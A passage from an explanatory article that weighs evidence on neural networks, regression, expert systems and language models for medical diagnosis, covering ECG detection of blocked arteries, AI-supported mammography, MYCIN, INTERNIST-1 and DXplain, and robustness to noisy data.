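3. It measures the height, length and slope of each wave in each lead.
4. It compares the measurements with diagnostic criteria and prints a statement such as "Acute MI".

The most important criteria concern the ST segment, the stretch between the spike and the hump, which normally runs level with the baseline. A patient meets the standard ST-elevation criteria if the segment is at least 0.1 millivolts above the baseline in two neighbouring leads. In leads V2 and V3, on the front of the chest, the cut-off is 0.2 millivolts for men aged 40 or over, 0.25 for younger men and 0.15 for women. Patients who meet the criteria usually go straight to a catheter laboratory, where a cardiologist opens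 the artery.

The rule is clear, but it is only a proxy for whether an artery is blocked. *Improved Detection of Acute Coronary Occlusion Myocardial Infarction* (Lindow, Nyström and colleagues, 2026) reports that studies have found a completely blocked artery in about 25% of patients whose infarction did not raise the ST segment. The signs in such patients are often slight and spread over several leads. Doctors can't reliably find the blockages the rule misses either. When two emergency physicians read the same 1,646 ECGs for Al-Zaiti's study, their agreement was only moderate (kappa 0.57, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

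### Queen of Hearts against the criteria

The Slovak company Powerful Medical trained Queen of Hearts, a convolutional network, on more than 18,000 ECGs labelled using angiograms. Lindow and colleagues tested it on 24,511 consecutive patients with chest pain at five Swedish emergency departments, of whom 467 (1.9%) had an infarction from a blocked artery. They used angiograms and high troponin levels, without looking at the ECG, to decide who had a blocked artery, except for 22 patients who died within three days without an angiogram, 15 of whom they counted as having one. The ECG could therefore have had little influence on the diagnoses the network was tested against.

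The comparators were the standard criteria, an extended set of criteria covering patterns that the standard ones miss, and the printed statements of the Glasgow program, a widely known ECG interpreter.

| Method | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen of Hearts | 52% | 99% | 51% |
| Extended criteria | 41% | 95% | 14% |
| Glasgow program | 32% | 98% | 26% |
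| Standard criteria | 23% | 98% | 17% |

The specificities are almost equal, but blocked arteries were so rare that even one percentage point matters a great deal. The network raised 237 false alarms and the standard criteria raised 504. When the network's cut-off was lowered from 0.5 to 0.15, the two methods raised nearly the same number of false alarms (494 and 504), and the network found 278 blocked arteries while the criteria found 107. This margin is far larger than in any fair comparison on patient records.

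The network found about 100 of the 107 blocked arteries that met the standard criteria and 143 of the 360 that did not, so it did more than apply the same rule with a better cut-off. One of the 143 was in a 68-year-old woman whose ECG the Glasgow program labelled as a harmless variant. The network also missed a few blocked arteries that met the criteria, including one in a 62-year-old man whom it scored 0.49, just below its cut-off. It missed 224 patients in all, and 167 even with a cut-off of 0.05, so a negative result does not rule out a blocked artery.

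Some features of the study may bias the comparison. Three of the researchers own shares in Powerful Medical, although the company ran the network without knowing the diagnoses. The researchers applied the criteria to automatic measurements, which tend to be smaller than a doctor's own, so doctors measuring with a ruler would probably have found more blocked arteries and raised more false alarms. Ambulances also take patients with obvious ST elevation directly to the catheter laboratory, so the criteria had already caught many of their easiest cases before the study began.

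A second network, in *Predicting Occlusion Myocardial Infarctions in the Emergency Department Using Artificial Intelligence*, gave a similar result, with a sensitivity of 62% compared with 27% for the criteria, both at a specificity of 97.4%. Its developers used the same Swedish patients, so this is not independent confirmation.

Sensitivity was much higher in studies of patients whom doctors had already flagged for a possible heart attack. *AI ECG Better Detects Severe Heart Attacks in Emergency Setting* (American College of Cardiology, 2025) covers 1,032 such patients at three US centres. The neural network Queen of Hearts detected 553 of the 601 confirmed heart attacks (92%) on the first ECG, while standard triage detected 427 (71%). The reported false positive rates were 7.9% for the network and 41.8% for standard triage.

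The 41.8% is the share of all alarms that turned out to be false (431 of 1,032). Every patient was in the study because of an alarm, so it counted all the false alarms at these centres but none of the patients whom doctors had rightly left alone. If the 7.9% has the same denominator, the network wrongly flagged about 82 of the 431 patients without a heart attack, a specificity of about 81%. Two other studies of patients sent to the catheter laboratory found similar figures. In *An artificial intelligence model for electrocardiogram detection of occlusion myocardial infarction*, the model correctly cleared 73% of 118 false alarms, and in *Performance of Artificial Intelligence–Powered ECG Analysis in Suspected ST-Segment Elevation Myocardial Infarction*, it cleared 80% of the 133 patients without an infarction. The network's specificity is far below 99% when the patients without a blocked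 artery have ECGs alarming enough to mislead doctors.

### Learning from data without a neural network

Queen of Hearts' lead in the Swedish study could come from its being a neural network or from its having learned directly from angiograms. The criteria and the Glasgow program detect something slightly different.

Al-Zaiti and colleagues' study helps separate them because its model was not a neural network. They collected ambulance ECGs from 7,313 patients with chest pain, leaving out those with an obvious ST-elevation infarction. Philips software produced 554 measurements for each ECG. Clinicians picked 24 they knew were related to poor blood supply to the heart, algorithms proposed others, and the final set had 73. The researchers then trained ten kinds of model on patients from Pittsburgh, including a logistic regression and a small neural network, and chose a random forest. A support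 vector machine, an older method that separates two groups by the widest possible margin, did about as well.

In 3,287 patients from North Carolina, 209 of whom had a blocked artery, the random forest had an AUC of 0.87. Doctors reading the ECGs scored 0.80 and the Philips software 0.75. The forest used only measurements from that same software, but replaced the written criteria with weights and cut-offs learned from patients whose arteries had been examined.

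The size of the advantage is harder to determine. The paper reports a sensitivity of 86% and a specificity of 98% for the forest, but its other figures show that these come from different cut-offs. The high-risk group contained 5.1% of the patients, about 168, and 54% of them had a blocked artery. That is about 90 of the 209 patients with one, so the cut-off with 98% specificity has a sensitivity of about 43%. The lower cut-off has a sensitivity of about 87% but a specificity of about 73%. The paper reports a sensitivity of 58% and a specificity of 93% for the doctors, and 79% and 80% for the software.

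The AUCs also flatter the forest somewhat. Doctors and software gave only a yes or no, and the AUC of a yes/no test is just the average of its sensitivity and specificity, while a graded score gets credit for every cut-off. (By that formula the doctors should have about 0.76 and the software 0.80, the reverse of the printed AUCs, so the paper may have swapped a pair of figures.)

A comparison with ambulance staff is more convincing. The staff used a version of the HEART score without troponin, and 54% of the patients they marked as high-risk had a blocked artery. Adding the forest's score found 85% more of the blocked arteries, and 50% of the flagged patients still had one.

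Riek and colleagues, from the same group, compared several neural networks with the random forest on 10,893 ECGs from the two regions, using ten-fold cross-validation. The table also gives average precision, which is roughly the positive predictive value averaged over all levels of sensitivity.

| Model | AUC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| ECG-SMART-NET | 0.889 | 0.587 |
| Network designed at the Mayo Clinic for another heart condition | 0.877 | 0.566 |
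| Image network, changed to filter each lead separately | 0.871 | 0.532 |
| Random forest on measured features | 0.864 | 0.514 |
| Standard image network | 0.857 | 0.537 |

The best network's AUC was 0.025 higher than the forest's. This is modest evidence that the network is better, because scores varied by about as much between parts of the data and the researchers were testing their own design. A standard image network, which mixes leads and time from the first layer, had a lower AUC than the forest. The networks did better when their structure matched the ECG, so that they analyzed the shapes in each lead first and then compared the leads. The researchers still used knowledge of the heart, but they built it into the arrangement of the layers instead of a list of measurements.

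Most of the gain over the written rules on ECGs thus seems to come from learning from angiograms, and a smaller part from a network finding its own features. These shares may change with more data, since Riek and colleagues had only 478 patients with a blocked artery. They also gave the networks a single cleaned-up heartbeat, which spared the random forest a disadvantage because conventional software had already done much of the aligning and cleaning for both methods.

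### Does better reading speed up treatment?

Higher accuracy on stored ECGs is useful only if doctors act on it. In the ARISE trial in Taiwan, researchers randomised 43,234 patients to care with or without alerts to doctors from an AI program that read ECGs. *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* reports that the median time from arrival to opening the artery was 82 minutes with the alerts and 96 minutes without. *AI Applications in Electrocardiography for Ischemic and Structural Heart Disease* notes that the groups in this comparison had only 77 and 68 patients, and that the analysis did not keep all patients in their randomly assigned groups, which may have favoured the alerts.

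Researchers in Busan, South Korea, switched an AI program's ECG readings on and off on alternate days for 1,524 emergency patients. *Real-Time Integration of an AI-Based ECG Interpretation System in the Emergency Department* reports that the program detected 96.7% of ST-elevation infarctions, as judged by an expert panel, while physicians alone detected 68.3%. The program's specificity was lower, at 75.9% against 84.5% for physicians. It was more sensitive partly because it flagged infarctions more readily, and the paper's summary doesn't give its sensitivity at the physicians' level of specificity.

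The largest recent trial, DIFOCCULT-3, included 6,007 patients with a suspected infarction. Cardiologists were randomly assigned either to follow the usual guidelines or to look actively for blocked arteries using clinical judgement, an AI-read ECG and a bedside ultrasound scan. Aslanger and Aggul (2026), in *The new occlusive/non-occlusive MI paradigm*, analysed the 4,089 patients without diagnostic ST elevation. The new approach identified 63.7% of the blocked arteries with a specificity of 79.9%, compared with 7.1% and 96.4% for the guidelines' high-risk criteria.

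This is strong evidence that the usual pathway misses blocked arteries, but weak evidence about the network, because it was one of several tools and nobody tested the others without it. The 7.1% also partly reflects how rarely doctors applied the guidelines' criteria. Powerful Medical's *PMcardio Reports Positive RCT Results and Late-Breaking Clinical Science for STEMI Detection* (2025) says patients in the AI-assisted group whose ECGs showed no typical ST elevation had their arteries opened nearly five hours sooner. When the company published this in October 2025, one-year results on deaths and readmissions were still to come.

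### Mammograms

For images, the strongest evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial of breast cancer screening with 105,934 women. In ordinary Swedish screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, a program gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The program also marked suspicious areas for them, according to Lund University. The radiologists still made the decisions.

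The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, those that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided beforehand that AI support would count as no worse if the upper end of the interval stayed below 1.20, and it narrowly did. A press release on ecancer, a cancer news site, says that AI "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the following years, but the interval includes 1, which means no difference, so the trial did not establish a reduction.

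Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without (p = 0.031), and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Given the roughly 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, these percentages imply that screening found about 340 and 260 cancers. Roughly two thirds of the gain in sensitivity therefore comes from finding more cancers at screening, and the rest from having fewer interval cancers. Some of the 80 extra cancers may be ones that the next round would have caught in time, or that would never have caused harm. Harmless tumours are a less likely explanation, because the gain occurred for invasive cancers and not for those still confined to the milk ducts or lobules, where harmless tumours are more common.

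MASAI compared radiologists who had AI support with radiologists who did not. It does not show how the program would do alone, or how much a simpler program, such as a regression or a random forest on features that specialists had defined in advance, would have helped. This hardly matters to a screening service deciding whether to adopt the program, but a claim that neural networks are better than other methods needs a comparison with simpler programs. Riek and colleagues made that comparison on ECGs, and the network's lead was small.

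## Do neural networks diagnose better than expert systems?

The written rules in the earlier comparisons, such as the Goldman protocol and the ECG criteria, each answer one narrow question. Larger expert systems come closer to a doctor's task because they take whatever findings a patient has and try to name the disease out of hundreds. Researchers trained the small networks of the 1990s mostly on single diseases, so a general comparison became possible only with large language models, which can take a case described in ordinary prose.

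### How MYCIN combined evidence

MYCIN, which Stanford researchers built in the 1970s, advised on antibiotics for serious infections and grew to about 500 rules. One well-known rule is roughly that if an organism stains gram-positive, is round and grows in chains, there is suggestive evidence (0.7) that it is a streptococcus. The 0.7 is a certainty factor, on a scale from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). According to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter on the program's development, the team needed such numbers because its medical experts kept using phrases like "lends credence to".

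If two rules with certainty factors X and Y support the same conclusion, MYCIN combines them as

X + Y(1 − X)

Suppose a second rule also points to a streptococcus, with a factor of 0.4. The result is 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.82, so the second rule closes 40% of the remaining gap to certainty. If the second rule counts against a streptococcus (−0.4), the formula becomes

(X + Y) / (1 − min(|X|, |Y|))

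which gives 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. MYCIN originally just subtracted the evidence against from the evidence for. Eight or nine supporting rules could bring a conclusion to 0.999, and a single contrary rule of 0.8 would then cut it to 0.199, just below the 0.2 at which the program stopped taking a conclusion seriously. With the new formula the same evidence gives more than 0.99.

Certainty factors resemble probabilities but do not behave like them. Ten weak rules of 0.3 each combine to give 0.97, even if all ten respond to much the same sign. Adams (1976), in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*, analysed the model using probability theory, and MYCIN's developers accepted much of the criticism. They conceded that there would be reason to doubt the method if MYCIN had to pick the single best diagnosis, but it only had to find a group of likely organisms and choose drugs that covered them.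 Some factors also reflected how dangerous an organism was, as well as how likely. The rule for burned patients gave extra weight to *Pseudomonas*, a bacterium that often kills and resists common antibiotics.

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) tested the program on ten difficult cases of meningitis. Five infectious-disease specialists at Stanford, three less senior people and MYCIN each prescribed drugs from the same written summaries. Eight outside experts rated these prescriptions, along with the treatment the patients had received, without knowing that one prescriber was a computer.

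| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" (of 80) | Cases in which most experts accepted the treatment (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 |
| Five Stanford specialists, average | 55.5% | 4.4 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 |

The best specialist scored 62.5%, only two ratings behind MYCIN, so the study shows that the program was about as good as the specialists rather than better. The experts also disagreed considerably among themselves. In all three cases where MYCIN failed to win a majority, it had prescribed penicillin alone and at least half of the experts wanted two drugs, but its drugs covered the true organism in all ten cases. The test measured treatment rather than diagnosis, though choosing drugs before the laboratory has identified the organism depends heavily on guessing the organism correctly.

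### Disease profiles

INTERNIST-1, from the University of Pittsburgh, covered all of internal medicine. Its knowledge base took 15 person-years to build and held over 500 disease profiles. *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) describes a profile as a list of findings, each with two numbers. The first, from 0 to 5, reflects how strongly the finding suggests the disease. The second, from 1 to 5, reflects how often patients with the disease have the finding.

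The program turns these numbers into points. In the profile of alcoholic hepatitis, recent drinking and tenderness over the liver add 10 points each, jaundice adds 4, and fever, which has many causes, adds 1. A patient with all four scores 25. About half of people with the disease lose weight, so the program subtracts 7 if the patient has not. It might subtract another 6 for a minor finding that alcoholic hepatitis does not explain, leaving 12. The program scores every disease that could explain any of the findings in this way, and chooses the highest-scoring one if it is at least 90 points ahead of its nearest competitor. Otherwise it prompts the user for more findings.

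INTERNIST-1 scores a diagnosis with a weighted sum, much like a logistic regression, except that the weights come from specialists' judgement. Patients with raised conjugated bilirubin in the blood usually have bilirubin in the urine as well, and INTERNIST-1 counts both in full. A regression that learned its weights from patients would tend to give each less weight because the findings overlap.

Miller and colleagues evaluated INTERNIST-1 on 19 of 42 published cases from Massachusetts General Hospital, rejecting the other 23 because at least one major diagnosis was missing from the program's knowledge base. The 19 cases contained 43 major diagnoses. INTERNIST-1 got 25 of these right, the hospital's own clinicians 28, and the experts who discussed the cases for publication 35. The program also named 11 diseases the patients did not have, compared with 13 for each group of doctors.

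That is impressive for 1982, but because of the exclusions, the study tested the program's reasoning rather than how useful it would have been on the ward. Miller and colleagues concluded that the program was not reliable enough for clinical use. Its most common fault was attributing a finding to the wrong cause. In one case it attributed a patient's low potassium to a brain disturbance from liver disease, when the low potassium had helped cause the disturbance.

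In *Performance of Four Computer-Based Diagnostic Systems*, Berner, Webster and colleagues (1994) tested the commercial programs DXplain, Iliad, Meditel and QMR (a descendant of INTERNIST-1) on 105 difficult cases that ten expert clinicians had written up from real patients. The proportion of correct diagnoses ranged from 52% to 71%, and no program was best on every measure. On average, 19% to 37% of the diagnoses were relevant, so a doctor would have had to sort through many irrelevant suggestions.

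### Recorded frequencies and doctors' estimates

The surgeon Tim de Dombal and his colleagues in Leeds took a different approach to acute abdominal pain in the early 1970s. Their program used Bayes' rule, which updates the probability of a disease as findings come in. For two diseases, it multiplies the odds before the examination by how much more common each finding is in one disease than in the other:

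odds after = odds before × ratio for finding 1 × ratio for finding 2 × …

In the Leeds trial, 85 patients had appendicitis and 149 had pain with no serious cause, so the starting odds of appendicitis against non-serious pain were 0.57 to 1. If guarding (tensed abdominal muscles) were 3.5 times as common in appendicitis, and pain that has moved to the lower right three times as common, a patient with both would have odds of 6 to 1, or a probability of 86%. The real program did this calculation for seven conditions at once.

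In 1971 de Dombal's team ran its diagnostic program on 304 patients as they arrived. The disease the program rated most probable was correct for 91.8% of them, while the most senior doctor to see each patient was correct for 79.6%. Senior doctors often saw the patient hours later, when the signs had become clearer, which should have helped them. The program recognized 84 of the 85 cases of appendicitis and wrongly suspected it in six patients without a serious condition. The senior doctors recognized 75 cases and wrongly suspected it in 27 such patients.

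Hasman's *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain* reports that the Leeds program did significantly worse when it used doctors' estimates of how often each finding occurs than when it used recorded frequencies. Some researchers at the time had thought that such estimates made large surveys of patients unnecessary. The result is a problem for expert systems, since almost all the numbers in MYCIN and INTERNIST-1 were estimates of this kind. It also fits the ECG evidence, where a random forest that learned from angiograms did better than written criteria applied to the same software's measurements. In both cases the gain came from replacing expert judgement with data, and neither needed a neural network.

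Hasman also describes a later study of 16,737 patients in British hospitals, in which diagnostic accuracy rose from 45% to 65% and the rate of unnecessary operations halved. Not all of this was due to the calculation. The structured form that doctors filled in for each patient seemed to improve their diagnoses by itself, probably because they collected more of the relevant findings. But few doctors used the program regularly. The desktop version took five minutes per patient, and attempts to extend the program to gynaecological disorders and indigestion failed.

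### DXplain against two language models

The expert system DXplain is still in use and now has more than 2,680 disease profiles and 6,100 findings. *Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model* (Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues, 2025) compared it with language models on 36 difficult cases from three academic medical centres. This seems to be the only direct comparison of the two approaches. The cases were more than 20 years old and, as far as the researchers could tell, had never been published, so the language models were unlikely to have been trained on them. The case writers had removed anything that gave the diagnosis away.

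The researchers asked the March 2024 versions of GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 for at least 25 diagnoses in order of likelihood, and took DXplain's top 25. The table gives the number of cases in which the correct diagnosis appeared.

| | DXplain | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere in the 25, without laboratory results | 20 (56%) | 15 (42%) | 14 (39%) |
| Anywhere in the 25, with laboratory results | 26 (72%) | 23 (64%) | 21 (58%) |
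| In the first five, without laboratory results | 10 (28%) | 7 (19%) | 10 (28%) |
| In the first five, with laboratory results | 14 (39%) | 13 (36%) | 8 (22%) |

DXplain performed as well or better in every row, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The differences in the first row came closest to significance, with p-values of 0.09 against GPT-4 and 0.08 against Gemini. With laboratory results, the p-values rose to 0.36 and 0.19. The title of Mass General Brigham's press release, *Traditional diagnostic decision support systems outperform generative AI*, overstates these results.

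The evidence for a difference between the programs is thin. If a diagnosis counts as found when it appeared in any version of the test, DXplain found seven that GPT-4 missed, and GPT-4 found four that DXplain missed. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance more than half the time. DXplain also had more chances to find each diagnosis, because it was tested on four versions of each case and the language models on two.

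The conditions may have favoured DXplain in other ways. All the researchers work at the laboratory that created it. Because the program accepts only its own vocabulary, three physicians marked the findings in each case, and two members of the DXplain team, who did not know the diagnoses, translated them into that vocabulary. The language models received the plain text. All 36 diagnoses were in DXplain's knowledge base, which would not be true of every patient's diagnosis.

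However, asking for 25 diagnoses may have hurt GPT-4's ranking. Feldman and colleagues cite a report by Rutledge in which GPT-4 had the right answer among its first six diagnoses in 61% of the same 36 cases. They consider this consistent with their 64%, but that figure covers all 25 diagnoses. In their test, the first five included the right answer in only 36% of cases, even with laboratory results. A different prompt, or just a different run, seems to have changed the order a lot.

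### Newer tests on written cases

GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 are several generations old, and general-purpose models have improved a great deal since early 2024, so the expert system's lead of three cases out of 36 has probably disappeared. Nobody seems to have checked. The other tests on case descriptions compare language models with doctors, a reference answer or each other, rather than with expert systems.

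*Evaluation of large language models as a diagnostic aid* (Ríos-Hoyo, Shan and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 on 75 consecutive cases from the same published series as the INTERNIST-1 evaluation. GPT-4 put the right diagnosis first in 22% of cases and in its top three in 42%, compared with 20% and 24% for GPT-3.5. These results can't be ranked against INTERNIST-1's 25 out of 43, because Miller and colleagues excluded every case with a major diagnosis the program did not know and counted diagnoses rather than cases.

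The largest recent test, by Arya Rao and colleagues, appeared in April 2026. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* reports that they tested 21 general-purpose language models on 29 standardized cases between January and December 2025, revealing each case in stages. Medical students scored the answers against the MSD Manual, a widely used medical reference. According to TechTarget's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning, study finds*, the models gave the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time once they had comprehensive data. But more than 80% of the time they failed to produce an appropriate differential diagnosis, the list of diseases a doctor should consider early on.

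HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) describes the study's main score as a measure of balanced accuracy over five areas of clinical reasoning, so a model that only names the final disease well cannot score highly. Part of the contrast between 90% and 80% may come from the marking, since a list of possible diseases can fail for one omission, while a final diagnosis is a single answer. The 90% is not comparable with the 64% in Feldman's study, because a case usually contains the test results that settle the diagnosis by the last stage, and Feldman's cases no longer contained those results.

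The early list is arguably the more important result for a doctor, because it can suggest a disease nobody had thought of and prompt the decisive test. A program adds little if it names the disease only after that test has come back.

### Mistakes that can be traced and mistakes that cannot

The main advantage of an expert system is that its developers can find out why it went wrong. DXplain missed nine of the 36 diagnoses in every version of the test, and Feldman and colleagues could give specific reasons. In a case of cryoglobulinaemia, a disease of abnormal blood proteins, DXplain's profile of the disease lacked one of the patient's key laboratory findings. In a case of aortic dissection, a tear in the body's main artery, the patient had had chest pain for three weeks, and the profile counted a long history too heavily against the disease. Someone can correct both entries in minutes and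 see what else changes. A language model has no such entry to correct because its medical knowledge is spread over billions of weights.

DXplain also shows which findings support each diagnosis. A language model can also explain its diagnosis, but the explanation may not reflect how it reached the answer, and Shin and Kim found that it does not always match the patient's record. Feldman and colleagues add that language models can invent facts and give different answers when asked the same question twice.

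Expert systems fail less visibly when a patient has a disease they do not cover. De Dombal's program always divided 100% of the probability among its seven conditions. Eight of the 304 patients had something else, including bleeding ovarian cysts and a perforated bowel cancer, and the program could not indicate this. INTERNIST-1 would have faced the same problem in more than half of the published cases that Miller and colleagues considered. Specialists need years to widen an expert system's coverage, whereas a language model learns about rare diseases from its training text.

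That breadth makes language models harder to test fairly, because a model whose training data included a published case, or a discussion of it, may be reproducing the answer rather than working it out. The Massachusetts General Hospital cases appear in a major journal, and the MSD Manual is free online. Unpublished cases avoid the problem, but they are scarce, which is one reason Feldman's study had only 36.

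Using both kinds of program may work better than either. In at least one version of the test, DXplain listed the right diagnosis in 27 of the 36 cases, and GPT-4 or Gemini listed it in six of the other nine, for a total of 33 cases. However, a doctor would have had to read up to 75 suggestions per case. Mass General Brigham reports preliminary work on a more practical combination, in which a language model extracts the findings from a doctor's notes and passes them to DXplain. This would remove the slow data entry that kept doctors from using de Dombal's program, and the diagnosis would still come from a knowledge base that people can read.

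## Are neural networks robust to noisy and missing measurements?

Advocates of neural networks have long claimed that they tolerate bad data, as well as being more accurate. Patient records contain many errors and gaps because nurses mistype values, patients misremember when the pain began, and doctors skip tests. A method that handled these problems better would be useful even if it were no more accurate on clean data.

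### The claim and the evidence behind it

In *Comparison of artificial neural network and logistic regression models*, Eftekhar, Mohammad and colleagues (2005) make the typical claim that neural networks "show robust performance in dealing with noisy or incomplete data". They studied prognosis rather than diagnosis, predicting which of 1,271 patients with head injuries in Tehran would die. They randomly split the patients into 839 for training and 432 for testing, fitted a network and a logistic regression, and repeated this 1,000 times with new splits.

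Eftekhar and colleagues did not test whether neural networks are robust to noisy or missing measurements. They acknowledge excluding patients with missing values, and they describe no test with added noise. On complete records, the network had an average AUC of 0.965 and the regression 0.954. At a threshold of 50%, the regression classified 96.4% of patients correctly and the network 95.1%. Only 7.5% of the patients died, so predicting survival for everyone would have been correct for 92.5%.

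The way the study encoded its inputs may even have made the models more sensitive to errors. The software needed yes/no inputs, so the researchers converted age and some other values to binary digits. In binary, 63 is 0111111 and 64 is 1000000, so a one-year error in a patient's age can change all seven digits. A model has to learn from the training data that these two patterns mean nearly the same thing.

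Some recent papers add noise, but so little that a network could hardly fail the test. *Hybrid tuned deep learning model for breast cancer diagnosis using genetic data* credits its network with "extraordinary robustness" because accuracy was 97.46% at every noise level tried. The published percentages fit a test on 118 people, 115 of whom the network classified correctly each time. The AUC rose from 0.9945 without noise to 0.9969 at the level the paper calls best, a difference of three pairs of people out of 1,272. Noise this weak is a poor test of how the network would handle serious errors.

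Researchers also claim that methods other than neural networks are robust. *Improved bio-inspired with machine learning computing approach for thyroid prediction* calls a random forest robust because its accuracy fell only from 98.7% to 96.2% when the researchers deleted 20% of the entries, and to 96.0% when they added slight noise. In both cases, the share of wrong classifications roughly tripled.

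### Four kinds of bad data

A method can cope well with one kind of bad data and badly with another, so it helps to separate them:

- Random error differs from one measurement to the next and averages out to zero. Two troponin tests on the same blood sample, for example, give slightly different results.
- Systematic error pushes every measurement in the same direction, as when a machine always reads too high.
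- Missing values are measurements that nobody took or recorded.
- Irrelevant variables are correct measurements that have nothing to do with the disease.

If a laboratory's machine reads troponin 5 nanograms too high, the MACS regression adds 0.34 to every patient's log-odds. The ranking of patients and the AUC stay the same, but the predicted risk for the 62-year-old man with chest pain rises from 26% to 33%. Random error instead changes the ranking.

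*A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare* (Balendran, Beji and colleagues, 2025) found eight meanings of "robustness" in 274 publications. These include robustness to noisy inputs, missing values, wrong diagnoses in the training data and deliberately altered images. A claim that a model "is robust" therefore means little unless the researchers specify the type and size of the disturbance.

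### The best that any method can do

Random error destroys information, and no method can restore it. Suppose that a measurement follows a bell curve in both ill and healthy patients, with a standard deviation of 1, and that the average is 1.5 higher in the ill. Take one ill and one healthy patient at random. The difference between their readings has an average of 1.5 and a variance of 1 + 1 = 2, so the chance that the ill patient has the higher reading is

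AUC = Φ(1.5 / √2) = Φ(1.06) = 0.86

where Φ(z) is the probability that a value from a standard bell curve is below z. Now add random error with a quarter of the original variance. The variance of the difference rises to 2.5, and the AUC becomes Φ(1.5/√2.5) = 0.83.

A network can't improve on 0.83 here because a higher reading always means a higher risk, so ranking patients by the reading is already the best possible ranking. Robustness therefore concerns only the loss beyond what the noise makes unavoidable. If a model falls from 0.86 to 0.80, only the 0.03 below 0.83 counts against its robustness.

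The same calculation shows that "different" measurements do help. In the table, these measurements vary independently of each other among the ill and among the healthy, and each separates the two groups by 1.5 standard deviations.

| Data available | Best possible AUC |
|---|---|
| One measurement without error | 0.86 |
| The same measurement with error | 0.83 |
| Average of two readings with error | 0.84 |
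| Two different measurements without error | 0.93 |
| Two different measurements, one with error | 0.92 |

Repeating the test recovers part of the loss with any model. Adding a second kind of measurement raises the AUC much more and makes the error in the first one matter less. A regression fitted to clean data would weight the two measurements equally, and without adjustment it would reach an AUC of 0.921 on the noisy data, compared with the best possible 0.923.

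Much of the tolerance to noisy and missing measurements that researchers have observed in neural networks may come from overlap among the input variables. Baxt's network, for example, had 40 variables per patient, many of them related, and any reasonable method would have benefited from that.

### How noise changes a model's weights

Noise in the training data makes a regression's weights smaller. In the example above, the correct weight for the measurement is the distance between the groups divided by the variance, or 1.5/1 = 1.5. With the added error it is 1.5/1.25 = 1.2. In general, random error in a single measurement multiplies its weight by

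variance without error / (variance without error + variance of the error)

which is 0.8 here. Intuitively, part of the difference between two patients' readings is now just error, so a difference of one unit is weaker evidence than before.

The smaller weight is correct if new patients' measurements are equally noisy. But if researchers develop a model on careful measurements and a hospital uses it on noisier ones, the model keeps the weight of 1.5 and its predicted risks are too extreme, with a calibration slope of 0.8. If half the patients are ill, a patient whose reading is 2 units above the midpoint between the groups gets a predicted risk of 95%, when the true risk is 92%. This error does not affect the AUC, which is still 0.83, the best possible value for the noisy measurements.

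Neural networks have no equally simple formula. *Challenges for Predictive Modeling With Neural Network Techniques*, which deals with unreliable reports of what people eat, calls the theory for handling measurement error "nascent". Hu and colleagues suspect that noise hurts flexible models more, because these models tend to fit the noise unless researchers prepare the data carefully. They list noise in clinical tables among the features that favour logistic regression, which is nearly the reverse of the traditional claim, but they did not test this view in an experiment.

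Developers can make a network more tolerant by adding random noise to its inputs on purpose during training. To see why this works, take a linear model with weights w₁ to wₙ and inputs x₁ to xₙ, and add independent noise with variance s² to each input at every training step. Averaged over the noise, the squared error for a patient with outcome y is

(y − w₁x₁ − … − wₙxₙ)² + s²(w₁² + … + wₙ²)

Training a linear model on noisy copies of the data minimizes the ordinary error plus a penalty on large weights. This is the same as ridge regression, a standard statistical method, on the data without the added noise.

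The penalty also spreads the weight over measurements that carry the same information. If two tests always agree, weights of 2 and 0 give the same predictions as weights of 1 and 1, but the penalty is 4s² for the first pair and 2s² for the second. With equal weights, an error in either test has half the effect of an error in the test that had a weight of 2.

The computer scientist Christopher Bishop showed in 1995 that training a neural network with a small amount of noise added to its inputs has roughly the same effect as penalizing it for predictions that change sharply when an input changes slightly. This makes the network less sensitive to small measurement errors in patients like those it was trained on. The developer has to choose to train the network this way, and a statistician can get the same tolerance from a regression by adding a penalty.

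Making a model's output change less steeply with its inputs can reduce its accuracy, because real risks sometimes do change steeply. *Reliable Virtual Sensing* (2026) measured this trade-off on non-medical data, using models that estimate one quantity from other sensors' readings, some of which the researchers corrupted. Three modifications meant to make a network more tolerant of bad readings all reduced its relative loss under corruption but increased its error on clean data. Boosted trees did best on the corrupted data without any special protection. Another network had a small relative loss, but it was already one of the least accurate on clean data, so there was less accuracy to lose.

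### Irrelevant variables

A hospital record contains thousands of items irrelevant to any given disease, and plain neural networks handle such items worse than tree-based models do. Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022), in *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, compared the two on 45 datasets from many fields, trying about 400 settings per model on each. The tree-based models performed better however long the researchers tuned the networks.

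Removing the least important columns narrowed the gap between plain networks and trees, and adding columns of random numbers widened it. Boosted trees lost little accuracy even without half the columns, which suggests that a large share of the columns in ordinary tables is useless.

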